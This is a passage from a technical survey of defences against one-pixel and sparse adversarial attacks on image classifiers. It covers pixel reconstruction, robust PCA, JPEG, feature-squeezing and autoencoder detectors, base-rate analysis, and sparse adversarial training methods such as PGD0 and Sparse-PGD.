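A repair that leaves most of the image unchanged should do less damage. *Defense against N-pixel Attacks based on Image Reconstruction* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes altered pixels in three stages. According to Arvidsson and colleagues, the method builds a map of the differences between neighbouring pixels and a matching map of averages, then replaces a pixel with a neighbour's value if the difference is too large.

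In the example window, the eight neighbours average 54.5. The altered value of 255 is about 200 above this average, while the original value of 54 is only 0.5 below it. A threshold of 50 would easily separate the two cases, so the clean pixel would keep its exact colour.

Morshed and colleagues report a protection rate of 90% to 92% on CIFAR-10 for attacks on 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 pixels. They used 2,500 attacked images, with a plain convolutional network, a ResNet and a Network in Network as the models. The rate hardly changes with the number of pixels, which suggests that the altered pixels were mostly far enough apart for each to stand out from its surroundings. An attacker who knew the rule could group the pixels or choose colours just below the threshold. The rule can also harm clean images, because a bird's eye or a ship's lamp may be a single pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours.

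The patch selection denoiser, from 2019, uses a trained network to produce the replacement:

1. Add impulse noise to a few images many times over, so that there are many noisy copies of each. This noise replaces pixels at random positions with random colours.
2. Train a deep residual network to turn one noisy copy of an image into another.
3. Run the network on the image that needs repair, and compare the result with the original, one small patch at a time.
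4. Where the number of strongly differing pixels in a patch exceeds a threshold, insert the denoised patch. Keep the rest of the image as it was.

Step 2 follows a method called Noise2Noise and needs no clean images. The network cannot predict where the noise in the second copy will fall, so its best prediction is close to the clean value. How close depends on how training penalises errors. Suppose the true value is 40, and a random value replaces it in 10% of the copies. The best prediction is the average, about 49, if training penalises squared errors, and the median, exactly 40, if it penalises absolute errors.

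The denoiser's developers report success rates of 98.6%, 98.0% and 97.8% against attacks on one, three and five pixels of CIFAR-10 images, and 98.9% against JSMA. In their review, Morshed and colleagues list ResNet and Network in Network among the models in the denoiser study. They also give the 98.6% figure, but elsewhere they put the denoiser's accuracy at 90%.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how the method affects clean images. The developers report almost no side effects, while Arvidsson and colleagues object that the method degrades images because it replaces patches whether or not there was an attack. Morshed and colleagues list altered clean images as a limitation and intact clean images as a result in the same table row. The effect on clean images depends largely on the threshold in step 4. A one-pixel attack may produce only one strongly differing pixel in a patch, so the threshold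 has to be very low, but then any natural speck that the network smooths away will also trigger a replacement.

### Separating the image from isolated errors

Husnoo and Anwar (2021), in *Do not get fooled*, treat the altered pixel as an error that a mathematical decomposition can remove. Their method, robust principal component analysis, splits an image X into two parts, X = L + S. The rows of L are mixtures of a few basic patterns, as in an image with large, regular areas, while S is zero almost everywhere and should contain the altered pixel. In its standard form, the method looks for the split that minimises

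‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁

The first term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of L and is small when a few patterns describe the image well. The second is the sum of the absolute values in S, weighted by λ.

Accelerated proximal gradient is a fast way to solve this problem. It no longer requires L and S to add up exactly to X and adds a penalty for the mismatch instead:

μ(‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁) + ½‖X − L − S‖²

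As μ approaches zero, the solution approaches that of the original problem. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Extrapolate L and S from their last two estimates, which speeds up the search.
2. Compute the mismatch X − L − S and add half of it to each part.
3. Reduce every singular value of L by μ/2 and move every entry of S towards zero by λμ/2. Values that would cross zero become zero.
4. Lower μ.

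When the estimates settle, the classifier receives L.

The choice of λ determines which pixels the method removes as errors. Consider a black image with a horizontal bar of m pixels, all of brightness a. Placing the bar in L adds a√m to the objective, and placing it in S adds λma, so the method removes the bar if m is less than 1/λ². With λ = 0.5, it removes bars of up to three pixels and keeps those of five or more. (At four pixels, the two amounts are equal.) A diagonal line of m pixels adds ma if placed in L, so the method removes it at any length if λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, the repair would therefore remove a single altered pixel but also a thin diagonal rope, and it would keep a five-pixel horizontal bar drawn by an attacker. A common default for a 32 by 32 image is λ = 1/√32, or about 0.18, which would remove horizontal bars of up to 31 pixels.

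Morshed and colleagues report a "restored accuracy" of 98.7% for this method, using LeNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The best λ, which the user has to find by hand, was 0.5. The 98.7% could be the accuracy on MNIST, whose small greyscale images of handwritten digits are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images, or the share of attacked images that the repair restored. It is unlikely to be the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, because LeNet's accuracy is well below that even on clean CIFAR-10 images.

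The review also misattributes a related figure. It reports an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes) of 0.982 for median smoothing, but in the study by Arvidsson and colleagues that value is for the all-convolutional network trained with rotated and shifted copies of images, before any attack or repair. Arvidsson and colleagues say the proximal gradient method leaves image quality intact, but that claim would need a test on images with fine detail.

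*Get your Foes Fooled* (Khowaja, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a related repair to protect medical images from reconstruction by an outsider. Its system alters pixels on the user's side with JSMA and removes the changes on a server. The server also receives information derived from the map that guided the changes, and a defender against a real attack would not have that information. The paper's formula subtracts the error term where the standard form adds it, so it would reward large errors.

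### JPEG compression

JPEG compression is a convenient repair to try because almost every image program includes it. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a uniform area to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are larger for most of the fine patterns, so weak fine detail disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

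This works well against attacks that change every pixel slightly, but a single strong change is harder to remove. A pixel that is 150 steps brighter than a flat background adds at most about 36 to the strength of a pattern. At quality 20, which is very low, the standard step for the finest brightness pattern is 248, so the pixel's contribution rounds to zero. For several coarse patterns the step is only 25 to 40, and part of the contribution remains as a faint ripple across the block. At quality 75, the steps are about a fifth as large, so much more of the pixel remains.

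Most of the evidence for JPEG compression concerns other attacks, so it does not show that JPEG stops a one-pixel attack. Morshed and colleagues report that in a study by Cucu, Valenzise and colleagues (2023), compression at quality 20 reduced attack success to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 with VGG16. That result is for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount, although the study's title, *Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks Using JPEG Compression and One-Pixel Attack*, suggests that it also tested JPEG against one-pixel attacks. ISTC-ARSA's *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* also introduces the defence with FGSM.

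The table sets the reported results side by side. The rates come from different networks and images, so small differences between them mean little.

| Repair | Data and models | Pixel budget | Result under attack | Effect on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | CIFAR-10; all-convolutional, Network in Network, VGG16 | 1 | Undid 56% to 74% of successful attacks | Not measured |
| Three-stage reconstruction | CIFAR-10; plain convolutional, ResNet, Network in Network | 1 to 15 | 90% to 92% protection | No figure |
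| Patch selection denoiser | CIFAR-10; ResNet, Network in Network | 1, 3, 5 | 98.6%, 98.0%, 97.8% success | "Almost no" side effects; no figure |
| Proximal gradient | CIFAR-10, MNIST; LeNet | 1 | 98.7% restored accuracy | Image quality reportedly intact; no figure |
| JPEG, quality 20 | CIFAR-10; VGG16 | None (FGSM) | Attack success down to 12.5% | Visible artefacts; no figure |

Only the median filter's results are detailed enough to calculate robust accuracy, so its lower rate does not prove that it is the worst choice. In their summaries of the reconstruction, denoising and proximal gradient methods, Arvidsson and colleagues mention no test with an attacker who knew about the repair, so it is safest to read these methods' high rates as results against an attacker who did not.

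### Repair methods from 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025) defend against sparse attacks by repairing medical images with a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it without the noise. They tested the method only on pixel attacks and warn that it may not protect against attacks that change the whole image.

Most current research has the opposite gap. It usually calls the repair "purification" and tests it against small changes to many pixels. *PurSAMERE* (2026) evaluates its purifier on CIFAR-10 mainly with changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value. Further tests limit the overall size of the change, not the number of pixels changed. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies purification by image compression and describes attacks of the same general kind. One-pixel attacks usually change the pixel by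 far more than 8 steps, so a purifier that removes 8-step changes may leave the altered pixel clearly recognisable.

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) repairs a suspect image by attacking it a second time. An attacked image often lies close to the boundary with its original class, so a second attack tends to push it back. The method recovered labels more consistently than JPEG compression, blurring or a denoising autoencoder, but the tests used attacks that are not limited to a few pixels. Arvidsson and colleagues describe earlier work that applied the same idea to one-pixel attacks, with success rates of 93% to 95%. Unlike a filter, this repair needs a detector to run first, because attacking a clean image would create an error.

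Newer purifiers based on diffusion models, which generate a cleaned version of the image, seem harder to bypass than filters. Attacks that need gradients often get them through a repair step by treating the step as if it left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works well against averaging filters, Gaussian blur and JPEG, whose output stays close to the input, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. This advantage may not help against one-pixel attacks, because they can search with differential evolution, which uses no gradients. An attacker who can query the complete system can score each candidate pixel by the system's output after the repair.

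## Flagging attacked images

Repairing every image also changes the clean ones. A detector avoids this by first computing a score for each image. The operator flags images whose scores exceed a threshold, and the rest go to the classifier unchanged.

Unlike a method that only locates the altered pixel, a detector must also give clean images low scores. It therefore needs a sign that is common in attacked images and rare in clean ones. Sparse attacks produce two such signs: slight changes to the attacked image easily change the classifier's answer, and the altered pixels look out of place.

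### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, test how easily the classifier's answer changes. They simplify, or "squeeze", the image in a way that matters little to a person, run the classifier on both versions, and add up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. This sum is the L1 distance:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of probabilities for image x. The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if the classifier assigns probability 1 to one class before squeezing and to a different class afterwards.

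Suppose a classifier gives an attacked photograph of a cat probabilities of 5% for "cat", 90% for "dog" and 5% for "bird". After squeezing, the probabilities are 85%, 10% and 5%, so the score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0, or 1.6. A clean photograph's probabilities might change from 92%, 5% and 3% to 80%, 15% and 5%, for a score of 0.24. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would flag only the attacked image.

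For colour images, the detector combines three ways of squeezing. The first rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels instead of 256. The second is a median filter with a 2 by 2 window. The third, non-local means, replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area. The detector uses the largest of the three distances between the classifier's output on the original image and its outputs on the squeezed versions, so it needs four classifier runs per image.

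Xu and colleagues set the threshold using clean images alone, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack to expect. They picked a value that no more than 5% of the clean images exceeded. The table shows the results for sparse attacks. Each attack had two versions, one aimed at the next class in the list and one at the class the classifier considered least likely.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Pixels changed (average) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
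|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Carlini and Wagner | 19 and 25 | 98% and 100% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | JSMA | 81 and 100 | 84% and 88% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | Carlini and Wagner | 150 and 250 | 98% and 100% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | Carlini and Wagner | 37 and 47 | 91% and 94% | 4.0% |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | JSMA | 37 and 42 | 100% and 100% | 4.0% |

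Most of these detection rates come from only about 50 successful attacks, so differences of a few points mean little. The ImageNet row also shows that a threshold can perform worse on new images than on those used to set it. Xu and colleagues aimed for at most 5% false alarms there too, but had only about 450 clean images for setting the threshold.

The median filter was responsible for almost all the detection of sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 filter alone achieved the same four detection rates as the combination. Rounding the colours was nearly useless, because a pixel that an attacker has turned white is still white after rounding.

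A larger window does not improve detection, although it removes altered pixels more thoroughly. With a 3 by 3 window, the detection rate for JSMA on CIFAR-10 fell to 4% and 8%. The stronger blur changed the classifier's answer on so many clean images that the threshold had to rise to 1.94, close to the maximum of 2. JSMA images probably seldom score that high, since the classifier was only about 40% confident in their wrong class.

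Using the filter only for detection also protects clean accuracy. When Xu and colleagues classified the filtered images directly, the 2 by 2 filter lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 89.3%. The detector uses the filtered copy only to compute the score, and the classifier still labels each unflagged image from the original.

Xu and colleagues did not test one-pixel attacks. As a rough guide, a 3 by 3 median filter undid about two thirds of successful one-pixel attacks in an experiment by Arvidsson and colleagues. When the filter does not restore the right class, the classifier's outputs before and after filtering often stay similar, so the score stays low. Even when it does, the score may stay below the threshold if the classifier was unsure to begin with. The detection rate for these attacks may well be far below the 98% to 100% in the table.

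Other squeezing methods suit other attacks. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that no single image transformation detected every kind of attack, and they trained a network to combine the scores of nine. They tested no sparse attacks, so their results do not show whether the combination would detect those better than a median filter does.

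All these figures are for an attacker who does not know about the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defeated an early version of feature squeezing with images that the classifier got wrong both before and after squeezing.

### Inpainting and a Siamese network

Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, look for the altered pixels' unusual appearance instead. An attacker with a small pixel budget tends to make strong changes to scattered pixels. When Zuo and colleagues ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, about 90% of the altered pixels ended up with an extreme value. Their system, AEPecker, fills in such pixels and compares the result with the original image:

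1. Scale all colour values to between 0 and 1. In each channel, mark values below a lower limit, such as 0.1, or above an upper limit, such as 0.7. Ignore a high value if the pixel's other two channels also exceed 0.7, because the pixel probably belongs to a naturally bright area such as the sky.
2. Remove the marks from large connected groups of pixels, which are unlikely to be the attacker's work.
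3. Fill in the remaining marked values from their surroundings. This technique is called inpainting.
4. Feed the original and the filled-in image to a Siamese network, which consists of two identical networks with the same weights. Measure the distance D between their outputs, and flag the image if D is large.

For example, an attack may change a pixel from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). Step 1 then marks only the blue value, and step 3 replaces it with one that fits the neighbouring pixels.

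The Siamese network learns from pairs, each made up of a clean or attacked image and its filled-in version. Training minimises ½D² for a clean pair and ½ · max(0, m − D)² for an attacked pair, where D is the distance between the network's outputs for the two images and m is a fixed margin. This pulls the two outputs together for clean pairs and pushes them apart for attacked pairs until their distance reaches m. With m = 1, a distance of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.02 for a clean pair and 0.32 for an attacked pair.

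For each dataset, Zuo and colleagues trained a single detector on 10,000 images attacked with JSMA and 10,000 attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method. On CIFAR-10, it detected 99.5% of JSMA images and 98.4% of Carlini and Wagner images, with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. On MNIST, the detection rates were 99.3% and 99.1%, with 0.4% false alarms. The detector is small and took about half a millisecond to check a CIFAR-10 image.

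These results are better than those of feature squeezing, although the comparison is loose because Zuo and colleagues took the feature-squeezing figures from the earlier paper, which used a different classifier and far fewer attacked images. The difference for JSMA on CIFAR-10, 99.5% against 84%, is too large to be chance. The rates for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 98.4% and 98.1%, are practically equal.

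A detector trained on one attack also worked on the other. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained only on JSMA caught 99.4% of the Carlini and Wagner images, and the one trained only on Carlini and Wagner's attack caught 98.7% of the JSMA images. The second detector caught only 97.1% of the Carlini and Wagner images, with 5.5% false alarms. Zuo and colleagues omit the false alarm rates for the first two tests, so it is hard to tell whether the detector trained on JSMA was better or just flagged more images of every kind.

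The detector seems to depend little on inpainting quality. Zuo and colleagues replaced the inpainting with plain rounding of the colours, which leaves the altered pixels clearly visible, and still detected over 99% of both attacks with 2.1% false alarms. The Siamese network has probably learned to recognise isolated, extreme pixels in the original image. If so, it may also flag clean images with a small reflection or a faulty camera pixel, even when the classifier gets them right. The detector does not use the classifier's output, so one detector can serve several classifiers.

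Zuo and colleagues did not test the method on one-pixel attacks or on ImageNet. In a one-pixel attack, the changed pixel need not be extreme, because the search starts from colours around mid-grey. Step 1 would not mark a grey pixel on a black background. The method would also miss an extreme pixel that touched a naturally dark or bright area, because step 2 would treat it as part of that area.

### Autoencoders for pathology images

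In *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022) tested one-pixel attacks on digital pathology images related to breast cancer, taken from the TUPAC16 collection. The attacked classifier detects dividing cells in images of 64 by 64 pixels.

Alatalo and colleagues' variational autoencoder compresses each image from 12,288 colour values to 500 numbers, each described by a mean and a spread. It then rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from those distributions. Because it was trained only on clean images, it reproduces ordinary tissue well but leaves out a stray pixel. The difference between the image and its reconstruction is the score.

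The way of measuring this difference is crucial, since one altered pixel is a tiny part of the image. Alatalo and colleagues use the Minkowski distance:

score = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the colour values of the image and its reconstruction. With p = 2 this is ordinary distance, while a higher p gives more weight to the largest errors. Suppose every colour value is off by 0.02, except at an altered pixel, where all three channels are off by 0.8. With p = 2, the altered pixel raises the score from 2.2 to 2.6, which could easily be lost in the normal variation between images. With p = 7, the value that Alatalo and colleagues chose, it raises the score from 0.08 to 0.94.

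Morshed and colleagues tested the detector on 8,484 attacked images, and it flagged 7,993 of them (94.2%). Only 322 of the attacks had changed the classifier's prediction, and the detector flagged all of these. They list the result as "100% attack detection", which is correct only for the successful attacks. Because the detector missed none of the 322, its true detection rate for successful attacks is probably above 99%, provided that future attacks resemble these.

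Morshed and colleagues name false alarms on image artefacts as the method's main limitation. The study shows one clean image that the detector wrongly flagged and plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, but it does not give the false alarm rate as a number. A hospital would need that number to know how many clean images its staff would have to check.

Pathology images are also a favourable case because their colours are very uniform. Morshed and colleagues report that the attacks in a related study of the same dataset mostly used yellow, white or black pixels. When Alatalo and colleagues gave the autoencoder a photograph of a cat, it reproduced the shapes but got the colours badly wrong. An autoencoder for everyday photographs, where small bright details are normal, would have to learn a much wider range of colours.

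Even within pathology, the detector may need regular retraining. *Practical Attack and Defense Methods for Integrity of Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis on similar autoencoders, concludes that they can detect changes to just a few pixels but do not generalise well. The operator has to retrain the detector if new equipment or software noticeably changes the images' quality or colours.

### Other detectors for one-pixel attacks

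*OPA2D* (Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues, 2021) combines an improved one-pixel attack, a detector and a defence. Alatalo and colleagues describe the detector as a classifier that separates original images from attacked ones. According to Morshed and colleagues, the attack reduces the colour distance by 20%, which makes the altered pixel harder for people to notice. This should also make the pixel harder to find for any detector that looks for unusual colours.

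The published summaries don't make clear how well OPA2D's detector works. Morshed and colleagues give 49.41% as the "OPA2D detection" figure, but they list it in a column of attack success rates. Elsewhere they report an 81% "human detection rate", which may describe how often people noticed the change. They give no false alarm rate with either figure. Anyone considering OPA2D would need to take the detection and false alarm rates from the original study or measure them again.

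A simpler approach uses pixel statistics and requires no neural network. *An approach to detecting l0 optimized attacks on image processing neural networks* scores each pixel by multiplying its deviation from its nearest neighbours by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual its colour is given how the colours normally vary together. If any pixel's score exceeds a threshold, the method flags the image and can also identify the pixel. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 94.3% for one-pixel attacks and 98.3% for JSMA.

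A defender needs to know the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, but accuracy combines them. If half of the test images were attacked, an accuracy of 94.3% could mean anything from a detection rate of 88.6% with no false alarms to a detection rate of 100% with a false alarm rate of 11.4%. The method is still an attractive baseline because it needs little computation and doesn't depend on the classifier.

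*Efficient Detection of Pixel-Level Adversarial Attacks* (2020) trains a detection network, ADNet, for robots, which may face attacks on one to five pixels. Morshed and colleagues also list an exhaustive search on MNIST with a detection rate above 99%, but again give no false alarm rate.

Before adopting a recent statistical detector such as *USAD* (2026), a defender should check whether it can detect an attack from a single image. Xu and colleagues dismissed an earlier statistical test as impractical because it needed a large set of images and could not identify which of them were attacked.

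### Thresholds and base rates

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. The acceptable false alarm rate depends on the base rate, the share of images that are attacked. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 images are attacked and that a detector catches 95% of them, but with a false alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%. It flags 95 attacked images and 4,995 clean ones, so the share of correct flags falls from about 9% to under 2%. If 10,000 of the images were attacked, the same detector would flag 9,500 attacked images and 4,500 clean ones, and 68% of its flags would be correct.

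Xu and colleagues report results at two thresholds because they raised their threshold to match the false alarm rate of MagNet, a detector based on autoencoders. The table applies their rates to 100,000 images, 100 of them attacked. These rates cover all the attacks they tested, not only sparse ones.

| Dataset | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
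|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 84.5% | 85 | 4,925 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.9% | 62 | 1,279 | 4.6% |
| MNIST | 3.98% | 98.2% | 98 | 3,976 | 2.4% |
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.8% | 79 | 400 | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, the lower threshold catches 23 more attacks but produces about 3,650 more false flags, or roughly 160 for each additional attack caught. It is worth using only if a missed attack does more than about 160 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for cancer diagnosis, but it is unlikely to be for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

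Alatalo and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized both the detection rate and the share of clean images passed, which seems to give the two rates equal weight. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, however, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate affects 999 times as many images as a one-point change in the detection rate. An operator who expects few attacks should usually set a higher threshold.

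For at least half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, a detector that catches 95% of attacks needs a false alarm rate below about 0.1%. None of these studies shows that a detector for sparse attacks can reach this rate. Zuo and colleagues had no false alarms in one test of a detector trained only on JSMA, but the test included just 1,000 clean images. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 false flags per 100,000 images. To measure a rate of 0.1% reasonably well, a tester needs at least 10,000 clean images, preferably from the camera or scanner that the system will use.

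### What to do with a flagged image

The simplest response to a flagged image is to reject it. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the system gives no answer for one clean image in 20, which may be acceptable if a user can take another photograph. Xu and colleagues suggest that an autonomous drone could return to its base after detecting an attack. But if the drone's camera takes 30 images per second, the same false alarm rate would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms per second, so the drone would need a stricter rule, such as requiring a long series of flags before it turns back.

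The system can also repair the flagged image and classify it again. Zuo and colleagues do this with the filled-in image from their detector. Among CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the classifier, inpainting restored the right answer in up to 87.3% of cases for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 96.1% for JSMA, compared with 79.8% and 85.3% for a median filter. The two inpainting figures come from different settings, each the best of nine on the test images. A defender has to use one setting for both attacks, and the one that gave 87.3% for Carlini and Wagner's attack gave 88.8% for JSMA.

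Repairing only flagged images does much less harm to clean ones. Inpainting every image turned 4.4% of the correct answers on clean CIFAR-10 images into errors. With a false alarm rate of 2.0%, this share would fall to about 0.09%, provided that flagged clean images are no easier to damage than the rest. However, attacks that the detector misses are not repaired. With a detection rate of 98.4% and a repair rate of 87.3%, the system would correct about 86% of the Carlini and Wagner attacks if detection and repair failures are independent.

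Human review avoids most errors from false alarms but takes time. In the base-rate example, reviewers would spend 14 hours checking 5,090 images, at ten seconds each, to find 95 attacks. Alatalo and colleagues' detector sets suspicious images aside before they reach the classifier, so a pathologist could examine them. The reviewer should see the image enlarged, because a single altered pixel is easy to overlook at normal size.

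Xu and colleagues point out that an online service can also use flags on unsuccessful attacks to identify malicious users and block them before an attack works. Their detector flagged 22% of the failed attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.9% of clean images. The one-pixel attack sends the classifier thousands of versions of the same image, so even a small increase in a user's flag rate would soon be noticeable. However, many of those versions barely affect the classifier's output and would probably be flagged less often than the finished but unsuccessful attacks in Xu and colleagues' test. An attacker who has a copy of the model can avoid this monitoring by searching offline and submitting only the final image.

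## Retraining the model on sparse attacks

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label attacked images correctly, whereas detection and repair leave its weakness in place and try to keep attacked images from reaching it. The retrained model needs no threshold for flagging attacked images, but it mainly resists the kind of attack used in training.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

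min over θ of (1/N) · Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)

subject to ‖δᵢ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

N is the number of training images, and the loss L is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. The maximum represents the attacker's search for the most harmful change to each image within the pixel budget. The minimum represents the trainer's search for weights that keep the average loss low even after these changes. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer searches for an attack on the current weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images.

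The search has to be fast. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes over them require 5 million attacks. The differential evolution of Su and colleagues needs at least 12,400 classifier runs per attack, which would bring the total to over 60 billion. Training usually allows only 10 to 20 steps per attack. Random search achieves little in so few steps, and when Zhong and Liu trained a model with 20 steps of Sparse-RS, it gained almost no robustness. Training needs the gradient, but ordinary gradient steps tend to get stuck on the same k pixels. If the search misses the most harmful pixels, the model doesn't learn to resist changes to them.

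### PGD₀, the first attempt

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted projected gradient descent to a pixel budget and trained networks with it. Their attack, PGD₀, repeats two steps:

1. Move the current image along the gradient: z = x + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁. The division fixes the total size of the step at η.
2. Clip every colour value of z to the range from 0 to 1. Keep the k pixels whose change matters most, and return all others to their original colours.

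To rank the pixels in step 2, PGD₀ computes a gain for each one:

φᵢ = ‖zᵢ − oᵢ‖² − ‖zᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the pixel's original colour and cᵢ its clipped new colour. Suppose three grey pixels start at 0.5, the gradient step moves them to 0.9, 1.6 and 0.3, and the budget is one pixel. Their gains are 0.16, 0.85 and 0.04, so the pixel at 1.6 turns white and the other two return to 0.5. In the next iteration those two start from 0.5 again, however close they came to being selected, and the white pixel is usually selected again.

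Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten PGD₀ iterations per batch and a budget of 20 pixels. They then attacked 500 test images with CornerSearch, their black-box attack, using a budget of 10 pixels. The network still classified 46.0% of the images correctly, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary network. Clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.3%. On MNIST, with 15 pixels, PGD₀ training gave a robust accuracy of 39.8%, lower than the 55.4% from training against small changes spread over the whole image.

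Most of the gain did not hold against later attacks. Zhong and Liu repeated the training with the same settings on a PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, and tested it with 20-pixel attacks. The network classified 56.0% of the images correctly under PGD₀ but only 2.4% under the combined attack Sparse-AutoAttack. It had learned to withstand little beyond the pixels that PGD₀ tends to choose.

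### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu's own attack, Sparse-PGD, separates the colours of a change from its positions:

δ = p · m

The array p stores a colour change for every pixel, and the mask m is 1 at the k pixels under attack and 0 elsewhere. A mask of ones and zeros cannot change gradually, so the attack also keeps a continuous score m̃ for each pixel. It starts with random colours and scores, then repeats these steps:

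1. Compute the loss on x + p · m and its gradient.
2. Update the colours: p ← clip(p + α · sign(∇L)). The step α is a quarter of the colour range.
3. Update the scores: m̃ ← m̃ + β · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂, with the gradient taken with respect to the scores. For a 32 by 32 image, β is 8.
4. Set the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
5. Stop if the model now misclassifies the image. If the mask has not changed for three iterations, draw new random scores.

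The important difference from PGD₀ is that in step 3, a pixel outside the mask still receives a gradient, which depends on how much its stored colour would raise the loss. Suppose the budget is one pixel, and pixel A has a score of 1.0 while pixel B has 0.7. If B gains 0.2 in each iteration and A gains nothing, B replaces A in the mask after two iterations. PGD₀ would have reset B in each iteration.

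The stored colours need a similar fix, because the exact gradient in step 2 is zero for every pixel outside the mask and so would never improve those pixels' colours. Zhong and Liu therefore also offer an unprojected gradient, which replaces the mask with a smooth function of the scores. This updates every pixel's colour, including those of pixels not yet under attack. The unprojected gradient is better at finding new pixels to attack, while the exact gradient is better at refining the current set.

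Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time and measured how many CIFAR-10 images a previously hardened model still classified correctly. Under PGD₀ without restarts, the model classified 49.4% correctly. Separating colours from positions weakened the attack, raising the figure to 58.0%. Continuous scores then lowered it to 33.9%, and random restarts to 18.1%.

### From attack to training: sAT and sTRADES

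For training, Zhong and Liu run 20 iterations per batch. They pick one of the two gradients at random for each batch, which gives a robust accuracy of 61.7% at 20 pixels, compared with 41.5% for the exact gradient alone and 39.4% for the unprojected gradient alone. They also wait ten iterations instead of three before drawing new scores, because frequent restarts waste iterations in a short search. Waiting only three gave a robust accuracy of 51.7%.

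The third change is to train with a larger pixel budget than the one used in testing. The results below are for a test budget of 20 pixels.

| Pixel budget in training | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 20 pixels | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

The best training budget, 120 pixels, is 12% of a CIFAR-10 image. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) suggest that a large budget helps because a short search often picks the wrong pixels. Letting it pick more pixels increases the overlap with those that a thorough 20-pixel attack would use.

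Zhong and Liu combined the attack with two existing training methods. Their sAT trains the model on the attacked images alone. Their sTRADES, based on a method called TRADES, uses the loss

CE(f(x), y) + w · KL(f(x), f(x̃))

The first term, cross-entropy, penalises errors on the clean image x. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises any difference between the model's outputs for x and for the attacked image x̃, and is multiplied by a weight w, usually 6. For example, a model may give a clean photograph of a cat probabilities of 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and the attacked version 50% for each. The cross-entropy is then 0.11 and the divergence 0.37, so the loss is 0.11 + 6 × 0.37 ≈ 2.3, nearly all of it due to the attack's effect on the output.

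### Robust accuracy under scattered changes

The table shows CIFAR-10 results under Sparse-AutoAttack. It includes public models trained against changes spread over many pixels. Their training limited either the change to each colour value (l∞), the Euclidean length of the whole change (l2) or the sum of the sizes of all changes (l1). The last four rows use a separately trained model for each pixel budget.

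| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l∞ (four models) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| l2 (four models) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| l1 (two models) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD₀ | 77.5–85.8% | 15.1% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0–90.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
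| sAT | 80.9–86.4% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
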